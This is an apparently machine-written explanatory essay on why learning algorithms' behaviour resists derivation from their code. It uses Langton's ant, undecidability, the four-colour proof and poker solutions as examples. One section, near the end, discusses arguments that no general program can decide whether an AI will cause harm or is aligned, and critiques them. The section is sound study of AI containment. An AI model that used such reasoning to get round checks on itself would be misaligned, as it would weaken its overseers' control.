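# Why the behaviour of learning algorithms often cannot be derived from their specification

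## What it means to predict an algorithm from its specification

An algorithm is a list of instructions that a computer carries out step by step. In a learning algorithm, some of those instructions adjust the program's own stored numbers in response to data, which changes its later outputs. Such programs rank posts on social networks, set prices, trade shares and answer questions in ordinary language. Their developers have the full code but often cannot work out on paper what the programs will do once people use them.

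Someone who knows a program's specification must still work out its consequences. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that people commonly believe machines can never surprise anyone because they falsely assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once. For some programs, working out the consequences takes a line of algebra, but for others nobody knows a quicker way than running the program.

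### The basic terms

The specification of an algorithm is everything its developers write down or fix before it runs. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four components of its specification: the architecture, which gives the form of the function; the training data; the task, a formula that scores performance; and the learning rule, which changes the weights at each step. The environment is whatever the algorithm acts on and receives input from, including people and other algorithms. A specification seldom describes the environment in full, and usually contains at most a sample of it, as training data.

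Turing also sketched a machine that a teacher trains by reward and punishment. Events that lead up to a reward become more likely to recur, and events that lead up to a punishment become less likely to. Researchers now call this reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, tries actions and uses the rewards it receives to adjust its policy, which is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation.

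Suppose a news site has two headlines, A and B, for the same story, and a program picks one for each visitor. A click earns a reward of 1 and no click earns 0. The program keeps a score for each headline, starting at 0.5, and after each visit it moves the shown headline's score one tenth of the way towards the reward. Nine times in ten it shows the headline with the higher score (A, if they tie), and otherwise it shows the other. The first visitor sees A and clicks, so A's score rises to 0.55. The second visitor sees A and does not click, so its score falls to 0.495. B is now ahead at 0.5, and the third visitor will probably see it. The program's policy has changed even though its code is the same. Turing explained this apparent paradox by distinguishing the rules for learning, which stay fixed, from the rules that learning alters, which have "only an ephemeral validity".

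Part of this program's behaviour can be predicted analytically, which means working it out by mathematics without running anything. If every visitor clicks on A with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then A's score after *n* showings, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, is *p* + (0.5 − *p*) × 0.9ⁿ. If *p* is 0.2, the average after ten showings is about 0.30. This is a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer directly with a fixed number of standard operations. The alternative is simulation, which means running the program, or a copy of it, and observing the result. The formula depends on an assumption about the visitors that is not in the program. If people tire of a headline they keep seeing, *p* falls as the program runs, and the formula is wrong even though the code is the same.

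Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that is not described in its rules and appears only when the parts interact. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example of a flock of birds. Each bird stays near its neighbours, matches their direction and avoids crowding them, and the flock moves as an ordered body although no bird follows a rule about flocks. The paper's definition of emergence is stronger than the one here because it also requires that nobody can deduce the new properties by analysing individual components. But a definition should leave open whether a good enough mathematician could have derived the flock from the three rules and the number of birds.

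### Secrecy and complexity

People call an algorithm a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but not follow what happens in between. This can happen because the program is secret or because it is too complex to follow, and Turing's paper has an example of each. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. Secrecy was the only obstacle, since any patient reader could have calculated the next reply if Turing had published the program. He also described a learning machine whose teacher, he expected, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although nobody is hiding anything from the teacher. Disclosure does not help in this case because the obstacle is the machine's complexity.

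Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself. Technical illiteracy makes published code useless to people who cannot read it, but training or a hired expert removes that obstacle.

In January 2026 the social network X published source code for its "For You" feed, which selects posts for each user. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the release lacked the training data and the final model, and apparently also the weightings that decide how much each kind of reaction counts. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the published code "redacted". An earlier release had similar gaps. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the documentation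 for that earlier release gave some weights, with a reply counting 27 times as much as a like, but the release was not enough to explain the algorithm without the model's features, parameters and data.

On 13 August 2026, X published the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, adds that the release covers the model configuration, the filters and details of the core ranking system. The January criticism is therefore out of date on the weights. But Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz institute, made another point in January that still holds. He said that earlier versions of the code contained preferences that anyone could read, whereas the newer feed relies on a trained model that has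 learned from users' reactions what attracts attention. The published weights set how much a copied link counts relative to a like, but which posts get their links copied depends on the trained model and on several hundred million people.

Neural networks are complex enough to be hard to understand even when nothing about them is hidden. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as "structurally transparent" even though their inner workings elude understanding. Simon and Kunin's group stress that researchers can record every weight and every update during training, and they conclude that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Stein and Raidl (2026) call the problem opacity in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, but they mean much the same thing, since they also assume a researcher with full access to code, data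 and settings.

Feedback is one proposed reason that a learning algorithm's behaviour is hard to derive from its specification. The learning rule changes each weight by an amount that depends on all the other weights, and each change alters the next round of changes. When the parts of a system depend on one another like this, researchers often cannot find an exact formula for the fine detail, so they run the process and generalise from what they observe. They have an advantage over meteorologists because a training run is the process they are studying, while a weather simulation only approximates the atmosphere.

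### The argument of *Machine behaviour*

The best-known statement of the general problem is *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review article in *Nature* with 23 authors from computer science, economics, biology and other fields. It grants that much of the difficulty comes from proprietary code and data. But it argues that source code, even when available, can be insufficient to predict what an algorithm will do, and it gives three reasons.

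Algorithms can show novel behaviour that is "impossible to predict with precision" when they interact with the world and with other agents. The article supports this with a study of ultrafast trading events in financial markets. Even where an exact solution exists, it can be "so lengthy and complex as to be indecipherable", for which the article cites the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps. The article adds that analysis becomes much harder when the environment changes, perhaps because of the algorithm itself. It gives no citation for this point, although elsewhere it cites a paper on feedback in predictive policing as evidence of bias.

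The evidence is weaker than the wording suggests. Records of market events can show that something unexpected happened, but they can hardly show that no analysis could have foreseen it. The four-colour proof is mathematics, not an agent in an environment, so it supports the claim about algorithms only by analogy. The point about changing environments is one of degree, since "much harder" does not mean impossible. Rahwan and colleagues write that some behaviours are "difficult or impossible to formalize analytically", which does not separate the difficult cases from the impossible ones. Their article gives good reason to expect difficulty, but whether a particular algorithm defeats analysis, and at which point, has to be determined for that algorithm.

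Rahwan gave a more usable criterion in a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*. A machine is of interest if its behaviour is "not completely derivable from its design". A washing machine does not qualify, because engineers can describe nearly all its functions and malfunctions in advance. A very simple program that reposts other people's posts may qualify once it interacts with people and other programs. By this criterion, how sophisticated a program is matters less than what it interacts with.

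From all this Rahwan and colleagues conclude that scientists should study machines in the way ethologists study animals, by observation and experiment in the settings where they operate. They borrow four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of ethology, and adapt them:

- Mechanism: what triggers and produces the behaviour here and now? For an early trading program, the answer may be a few simple rules for buying and selling.
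- Development: how did the machine acquire it? A reinforcement learning agent can pick up odd short-term trading habits from its own past actions and the market's response.
- Function: what does the behaviour achieve that makes it persist? A profitable trading strategy spreads when developers change employers or rivals copy it.
- Evolution: what history lies behind it? Early decisions about microprocessor design still affect computing today.

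The article acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Machines may behave in ways unlike any animal, and engineers can dissect and modify them far more easily. Engineers can also often restart a program from exactly the same state with one number changed, which field biologists cannot do with an animal. Derivation can still be useful alongside observation, depending on what one is trying to derive.

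### Four things one might want to know

Predicting what an algorithm will do can mean predicting its exact sequence of steps, its long-run outcome (such as whether it settles down and where), or an aggregate quantity such as an average over many steps or runs. It can also mean guaranteeing that a particular event never happens. For the same system, one kind of prediction can be harder to make than another.

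For example, when a single pendulum makes small swings without friction, its angle after *t* seconds is the starting angle multiplied by cos(*t*√(*g*/*L*)), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the length of the rod. Finding its position an hour from now takes one line of arithmetic, and a small error in the starting angle stays small.

If a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first, the equations of motion grow by only a few lines, but physicists have no general closed-form solution for them. For large swings the motion is typically chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start grows until two runs look nothing alike. Xu and colleagues write that chaos makes long-term prediction impossible, though short-term prediction remains feasible. The exact path therefore can't be predicted far ahead, but the other questions can still be answered on paper. With friction, the double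 pendulum ends up hanging straight down, whatever path it took. If someone releases it equally often from mirror-image positions, the average horizontal position of the lower weight is directly under the pivot, by symmetry. And if the two rods are equal, the two weights are equal, and the pendulum is released from rest with both rods 60 degrees from the vertical, the lower rod can never swing over the top, because that would take more energy than the system has.

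A closed-form solution does not always make the exact path predictable. Stein and Raidl give the example of the logistic map, a rule from population biology in which each value *x* produces the next value 4*x*(1 − *x*). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.53049, while 0.52 leads to 0.99577. Yet the rule has an exact formula: if the starting value is sin²θ, the value after *n* steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). The factor 2ⁿ doubles any error in θ at every step, so after thirty steps the error is about a billion times as large. The long-run average, however, is exactly one half for almost every starting value.

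Stein and Raidl mention a less artificial example, the classic model of predators and prey. Nobody can write a useful formula for each individual hunt, but researchers can describe analytically how the two populations rise and fall. Simon and colleagues hope for a similar theory of neural networks, one that accurately predicts the average case without giving rigorous bounds on the worst case.

For safety, the worst case often matters more than the average. A thousand runs without an accident give a rough upper limit on how often accidents happen under those conditions, but only a proof can establish that they never will. Turing showed in the 1930s that proofs of this kind have a limit, and his 1950 paper restates it using the question of whether a given machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. This question is undecidable, meaning that no single machine can answer it correctly for every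 machine. In Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, Rahwan and Cebrian infer that nobody can verify that code will always behave well without executing it. However, the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so proofs about particular programs may still be possible. Executing a program also cannot provide this verification, because it does not establish what the program will do after the observer stops watching.

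Such a proof exists for the headline program. Each update moves a score part of the way towards 0 or 1, so a score that starts at 0.5 always stays between 0 and 1. This holds for any audience, including one whose tastes change because of what the program shows it.

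## Langton's ant: a known rule with no known shortcut

The behaviour of the headline program depends on its visitors, and its code does not describe them. Langton's ant has no such gap, because its specification covers the environment too. The environment is an endless grid of square cells, each white or black, and the "ant" is a marker that occupies one cell and faces up, down, left or right. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton introduced it in 1986 in work on artificial life. It follows two rules:

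- On a white cell, the ant turns right, changes the cell to black and moves one cell forward.
- On a black cell, the ant turns left, changes the cell to white and moves one cell forward.

The ant does not learn, since its rules never change, but it changes the environment that determines its turns. No part of the process is hidden, and anyone can run it with a pencil and squared paper.

### The first steps and the three phases

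Suppose every cell is white and the ant faces up. It turns right, blackens its cell and moves one cell to the right. The next three cells are also white, so it keeps turning right and after four steps has walked round a two-by-two block, back to where it began. That cell is now black, so at step 5 the ant turns left, whitens the cell and moves to a new one. It turns right on each of the next three cells, which are white, and returns to the start after step 8. The starting cell is now white because the ant whitened it at step 5. Six black cells surround it in a pattern that looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees.

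This is a feedback loop, in which an algorithm's outputs alter its later inputs. The ant stores only the direction it faces, but the grid serves as its memory. Each cell's colour records whether the ant has left it an odd or an even number of times, and determines which way the ant turns when it next reaches that cell.

The symmetry comes and goes for about 500 steps. *How Long Can The Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes a path that then looks erratic until around step 10,000, when it suddenly becomes regular. The ant starts to repeat a cycle of 104 steps that carries it off diagonally, leaving a striped trail that researchers call the highway. Each cycle moves it two cells sideways and two cells up or down. From then on, a formula can replace simulation. By step one million, the ant will be about 19,000 cells away both horizontally and vertically from where the highway began.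 However, the figure of 10,000 comes from running the two rules, and nobody has derived it from them.

### A proof that the ant always escapes

Whatever the starting colours of the grid, the ant cannot stay inside a finite region for ever. Leonid Bunimovich and Serge Troubetzkoy published this result in 1992, and *Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) gives a short version of the proof.

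Suppose the ant stayed inside a finite region. That region allows only finitely many combinations of cell colours, ant position and direction, so one combination must eventually recur, and from then on the ant repeats a loop. The rules are also reversible, so each combination determines the one before it. Two different histories can therefore never merge, and the ant must have been in the loop from the start. It must then return infinitely often to every cell it has visited.

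The ant makes a quarter turn at each step, so its horizontal and vertical moves alternate. If one imagines the grid as a chessboard, each step also takes the ant between dark and light squares. The ant therefore enters any given cell either always horizontally or always vertically.

Now take the rightmost visited cell in the top row that the ant visits. The ant never visits the cell above this corner or the cell to its right. If it enters the corner horizontally, it comes from the left and must turn right and go down to stay inside the region. But the visit changes the corner's colour, so on the next visit the ant turns left and goes up, out of the region. If it enters vertically, it comes from below and must turn left to stay inside, and on the next visit it turns right and leaves. The ant therefore can't pass through the corner infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

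The proof covers infinitely many starting patterns without simulating any of them, but it does not show how long the escape takes. Etse gives upper limits. While the ant is inside a region, no colouring of that region can occur twice. For a colouring to recur, the ant would have to leave each cell on its route an even number of times, which is possible at a corner cell only if the route starts or ends there. The cells on the route have at least three corners, so at least one corner is neither the start nor the end. A region of *d* cells has 2ᵈ colourings, so the ant leaves within 2ᵈ steps.

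For a strip two cells high and *n* cells long (*n* at least 2), Etse gives the longest possible stay as exactly 6(*n* − 1) steps, or 594 steps for a strip of 100 columns. For a square of side *n*, Etse proves an upper limit of (*n* + 1)! steps. That limit is 3,628,800 for a nine-by-nine square, but an exhaustive computer search gives a true maximum of 679. The computed values are consistent with growth in proportion to *n*³, but nobody has proved that the maximum is bounded by any fixed power of *n*.

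### The highway conjecture

The escape theorem does not settle what the ant does after it leaves. According to the highway conjecture, the ant always ends up building the 104-step highway if only finitely many cells of the starting grid differ from the rest. No simulation has contradicted this. Etse described the conjecture as still unproved in 2026, and no proof seems to have appeared by early December.

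Generalised ants make it easier to judge how strong the evidence from simulations is. In a generalised ant, cells cycle through two or more colours, and a string of Ls and Rs gives the turn for each colour in order. Langton's ant is LR, which turns left on a fresh cell and is therefore the mirror image of the version above. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao ran each rule at least 100 million times, for 100,000 steps a run, from random patterns of 11 by 11 cells on an otherwise uniform grid.

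| Rule | Result within 100,000 steps |
|---|---|
| LR | Every run reached the 104-step highway |
| LLLR | Every run reached a highway, with a period of 52 steps in 99.88% of runs and 156 steps in 0.12% |
| LLRL | 22.95% of runs reached a highway, almost always with a period of 384 steps |
| LLRLRL | 1.52% of runs reached a highway, with 31 different periods |

Lutfalla (2025), in *The LLLR generalised Langton's ant*, reports that people used to believe that every rule made of some number of Ls followed by one R had a single highway. But LLLR has a second, which appeared in 0.12% of about 288 million runs. Someone who tried 100 random starts would have had an 89% chance of missing it. For LLRL, about three in a million of the runs that reach a highway reach one of the rare ones.

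Other rules depart further from the pattern. Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao prove that LLRLRL has infinitely many highways, with periods of 220 + 24*n* steps for every whole number *n*, but from an empty grid it had built none after ten billion steps. An earlier theorem shows that rules made entirely of doubled letters, such as LLRR, never build a highway from an empty grid. These findings don't disprove the conjecture for Langton's ant, but they do mean that millions of identical results are weaker evidence than they look. The three researchers accept that LR itself might have another long-run behaviour too rare for anyone to have seen.

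### Building a computer out of the ant's path

A theorem about what the ant can compute helps to explain why the conjecture has resisted proof. In *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, Gajardo, Moreira and Goles arrange black and white cells so that the ant's walk carries out a calculation. One colour of an input cell stands for "true" and the other for "false". In their NOT gate, which swaps true and false, the output cell starts as false. The ant enters from the left and visits the input cell. If the input is false, the ant then takes a path that crosses the output cell and flips it to true; if the input is true, it takes a path that misses the output cell, leaving it false. Both paths lead to the same exit.

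They also build an AND gate, and gates that copy a value or carry one value across the path of another. Together, these gates can form any logical circuit. The ant works through them row by row, and after the last row it reaches a pattern that sends it along a highway, so it cannot come back and change the output. Anyone who can predict whether the ant will visit a particular cell can therefore predict the output of any circuit.

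Gajardo, Moreira and Goles get from circuits to full computation by covering the grid with infinitely many copies of one circuit. Each row calculates the next state of a simpler system, which can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. The ant can therefore run any program, which makes some questions about it undecidable, such as whether a given block of colours will ever appear.

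This result needs a starting grid with infinitely many cells of each colour, although a short description can specify the grid. The question is open for finite starting patterns, which are the ones people simulate. If the highway conjecture is true, every such question about finite patterns is decidable, because we can run the ant until the highway appears and then calculate the rest with a formula. If the conjecture is false, there might be no general method for answering them.

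### Halting, Rice's theorem and irreducibility

A program that could answer the undecidable questions about the ant could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, either output from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

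In the early 1950s the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about a program's behaviour. One example is Turing's question of whether a program ever outputs "yes". To find out whether some program P stops, we can write a new program that runs P silently and then outputs "yes". The new program outputs "yes" if and only if P stops, so a method that answered Turing's question for all programs would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem covers every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, but not properties of the program's text, such as its length.

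Stephen Wolfram, a British-American physicist and software developer, introduced the term computational irreducibility in the 1980s for processes whose outcome cannot be found with much less work than running them. Part of this idea follows from a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. It implies that no single method can forecast the result of *t* steps of every program in far fewer than *t* steps. The proof again uses a program that does the opposite of its own forecast. Wolfram went much further in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), where he argued that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, and that irreducibility is therefore common in nature. This is a conjecture, which he supported mainly with computer experiments.

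Langton's ant shows that irreducibility is hard to judge by eye. At step 5,000 the ant's path looks as irreducible as anything Wolfram studied, but 5,000 steps later a formula describes it. Chaos doesn't explain the earlier disorder, since the starting state is known exactly. And although some questions about the rule are undecidable, a half-page proof shows that the ant eventually leaves any finite region.

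The Collatz rule in arithmetic is a similar case. It halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1, and mathematicians conjecture that every starting number eventually reaches 1. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that John Conway proved in 1972 that a family of such rules is undecidable, but that his proof does not settle the case of 3*n* + 1. The paper suggests that the rule is irreducible, but labels this a conjecture because a problem that is "hard for currently known methods" may not be provably hard.

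Individual programs can also have shortcuts when the general problem has none. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a language model working on small Turing machines from the Busy Beaver problem, a search for the longest-running programs that eventually stop. Simulating these machines for longer reveals less and less, because each new event of interest takes more steps than the last. The model instead guesses a rule that skips many steps at once, then tests it on tape patterns it chooses. One test revealed a case in which the machine halts, and the model added that case to its rule. The resulting rules are conjectures, but they describe in a few lines what simulation would take an enormous number of steps to show.

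### From the theorems to AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021), which shares two authors, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, with *Machine behaviour*, applied the halting problem to AI. A containment program that could always tell in advance whether another program would harm people would have to handle a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then does harm. The harm happens only if the calculation stops, so the containment program would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

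The mathematics is sound, but it does not rule out a checker that may also answer "cannot tell", because people can refuse to run any program it does not clear. They might lose little by refusing. The program in the proof, for example, ends with a harmful line, and a cautious inspector would reject it whether or not that line could ever run. There would still be a practical problem if the checker answered "cannot tell" about every system that anyone wants to use, which may well be the case for today's large neural networks. But neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's establishes this, and it would depend on those networks and the available methods of proof.

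In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo and colleagues (2025) use Rice's theorem to show that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a given non-trivial standard of alignment. More hopefully, they argue that developers could instead assemble systems from basic operations already proved to meet the standard, and add a rule that forces the system to stop after a limited time. Engineers do something similar when they choose a bridge design whose strength they can calculate. But nobody has a mathematical definition of acceptable behaviour for a general-purpose assistant, let alone a set of basic operations that provably preserve it.

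Another objection is that real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem decidable for them in principle. A closed finite system must stop or repeat itself, so one can run it until it does. Etse likewise notes that on a finite grid, whether the ant ever reaches a given cell is decidable. A language model with a cap on the length of its replies always stops, so one could find out whether it ever gives a particular reply to a prompt of 20 words or fewer by trying every such prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁹⁴ of these prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many to try.

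The objection is right about decidability, but that does little to help anyone who needs an answer. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues against treating efficiency as a mere practical detail once a problem is known to be computable. For finite systems, the useful question is whether any method is much faster than trying every case, and theorists have proved far less about this than about decidability.

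### What claims of "no shortcut" rest on

For most practical problems, computer scientists cannot prove that no fast method exists. Instead, they show that a fast method for the problem would also give a fast method for well-studied problems that they assume are hard. The result about the ant has this form. Predicting whether it visits a cell is at least as hard as evaluating any logical circuit, and most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that even a vast number of processors working in parallel could not drastically speed up circuit evaluation.

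The computer scientist Lance Fortnow defended this way of working in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He conceded that some of the assumptions were strong and uncertain, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them in the near future. One of his examples was a strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which gives a list of conditions on *n* true-or-false variables. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm takes exponential time, needing at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero.

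On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which the hypothesis ruled out. The result also refutes the strong version of the hypothesis. The next day, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented a second refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

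Many claims that other problems have no shortcut relied on the hypothesis and have now lost that support. One is that the obvious way to find *k* people in a crowd who all know one another is essentially the best possible. Fortnow notes that such claims may still be true, and that the algorithm offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities.

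The refutation also does not help anyone solve 3-SAT in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could hold an input large enough to benefit, and the statement that the refutation disproves is about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

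Two other assumptions were disproved in the same month. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why he had believed all three. His reasons were that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, and that it was his opinion. One of the assumptions was that finding three numbers in a list of *n* that add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps. It was slightly wrong, because Anthropic's new algorithm needs only about *n*^1.9992. The belief that the ant's first 10,000 steps have no shortcut rests on the same kind of evidence, since people have looked for one and not found it.

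Such claims are sometimes proved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture Leslie Valiant had made in 1979 about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table by multiplying entries together and adding up the products. The proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the table's size. The determinant differs only in that some of the products carry a minus sign, yet a fast method for computing it has long been known.

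## The four-colour theorem and solved poker: exact solutions too long to read

Nobody knows a formula for the first 10,000 steps of Langton's ant. Researchers have proved the four-colour theorem and solved one form of poker, though the proof and the solution are too long for anyone to read. Rahwan and colleagues use the four-colour theorem as their example, but poker is closer to their subject because its solution is a policy that a program can follow against an opponent.

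### How Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem

The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They argued by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest one, and four colours would be enough for any map with fewer countries. They showed that no such smallest map exists.

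Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with exactly three neighbours. If we merge that country into one of its neighbours, the new map has fewer countries, so we can colour it with four colours. When we restore the country, its three neighbours use at most three colours, so a fourth is free for it, and the original map did not need five. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if an argument of this kind shows that the smallest map cannot contain it.

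The proof also needs an unavoidable set, which is a list of arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them. The historian of mathematics Robin Wilson describes how Alfred Kempe derived a short one in 1879 from Euler's formula: the number of countries plus the number of meeting points equals the number of borders plus two, if the sea counts as a country. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. A map of *n* countries then has 3*n* − 6 borders. Each border belongs to two countries, so the average country has 6 − 12/*n* borders. This is less than six, so some country has five neighbours or fewer.

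Kempe thought he could show that countries with two, three, four and five neighbours are all reducible, which would have completed the proof in a few pages. In 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the case of five neighbours. Appel and Haken kept Kempe's two ideas but replaced the country with five neighbours by a long list of larger arrangements.

Appel and Haken built the list with a method called discharging. Each country starts with a charge of six minus its number of neighbours, and by Euler's formula the total is always 12. A set of rules then moves charge between nearby countries without changing the total, so at least one country must end with a positive charge. Every arrangement that could produce such a country goes on the list. When they could not show that an arrangement was reducible, they changed the rules to remove it from the list and added any arrangements the new rules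 required. The list they announced had about 1,900 arrangements.

A computer tested each arrangement by checking the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. The largest rings had 14 countries, according to the paper's abstract, which Celebratio Mathematica reproduces. A ring of that size has 199,291 colourings, even counting those that differ only by swapping colours as one. The computer scientist Richard Lipton points out in *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that checking even one arrangement by hand seems impossible, so the number of arrangements is not the main obstacle for people. The computer needed more than 1,000 hours. The proof published in 1977 fills 139 printed pages, and Celebratio Mathematica also lists a 251-page supplement on microfiche and a further 210 pages of check lists.

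### The objection that nobody could survey the proof

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had checked the whole proof by hand, or could. He argued that mathematicians accepted it because they trusted a computer, which made the theorem more like an experimental result than like earlier mathematics.

Mathematicians have since shortened the proof, but it still needs a computer. *The Four Color Theorem*, an article in the *MIT Undergraduate Journal of Mathematics*, describes a version by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas that uses the same method with 633 arrangements. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) simplifies the proof by using a longer list of 2,822 arrangements, all of which pass a simpler test of reducibility.

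In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research completed a version of the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. It covers both the unavoidable set and the calculations that show reducibility. A sceptic now has to trust only the core of Coq and the definitions in the theorem's statement, and that core is much smaller than Appel and Haken's code and hundreds of pages of diagrams. This largely resolves the worry about hidden errors, but it does not give a short reason why four colours are enough, and no proof that a person could check by hand seems to have appeared since.

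### Kuhn poker: a solution that fits on a few lines

The four-colour theorem can be stated in one line, but its proof is long. A solution to poker is itself long, because it has to specify what to do in every situation. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. When two players compete for the same money, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. Some learning programs never settle on an equilibrium, even in rock-paper-scissors, although people can calculate one by hand for small games.

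In 1950, Harold Kuhn published a poker game whose deck is just a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player either bets another chip or checks, passing without a bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

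A player who faces a bet should always call with a king and fold with a jack. It is harder to work out how often to bluff with a jack and how often to call with a queen. Suppose the first player always checks, and the second player always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack with probability *b*. If the first player has a queen and faces a bet, folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, for an average of (2*b* − 2)/(1 + *b*). Calling and folding are equally good when *b* is one third. If the second player bluffs more often than that, the first player does better by always calling, and if less often, by always folding. A similar calculation shows that the first player should call with a queen one time in three.

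The full solution is:

- First player: always check. If the other player then bets, call with a king, fold with a jack, and call with a queen one time in three.
- Second player: with a king, always bet or call. With a queen, check after a check, and call a bet one time in three. With a jack, bluff after a check one time in three, and fold to a bet.

The first player loses an average of one eighteenth of a chip per hand. In the other equilibria, the first player sometimes bets, but the average loss is the same.

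### How counterfactual regret minimisation works

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker that people play for money. Each player has two private cards, the players share five more, and there are four rounds of betting with fixed bet sizes. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of their 2015 article in *Science*, describe a program called Cepheus that plays it almost perfectly. Cepheus obtained its policy by playing against itself, using a form of counterfactual regret minimisation. The basic method has six steps:

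1. At every decision point, start by choosing each available action with equal probability.
2. For each decision point, calculate the average winnings from each action, given both players' current policies.
3. Subtract the average winnings of the current mixture of actions. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action every time.
4. Multiply the regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player were trying to reach it. This "if" is why the method is called counterfactual.
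5. Add the result to a running total for each action. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring negative ones.
6. Repeat from step 2, and average the policies over all rounds.

A player in Kuhn's game has checked with a queen and now faces a bet. In the first round both players act at random, so the opponent is equally likely to hold a jack or a king. Calling gives an average of 0, folding gives −1, and the half-and-half mixture gives −0.5, so the regrets are +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. The cards and the opponent's bet lead to this point with a probability of one in six. Weighting the regrets by that probability gives totals of +1/12 and −1/12, so in the second round the player always calls with a queen. Bluffing with a jack then loses money, so bluffs become rarer, which makes calling less attractive. The frequencies swing back and forth, but the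 average frequency of bluffing approaches one third.

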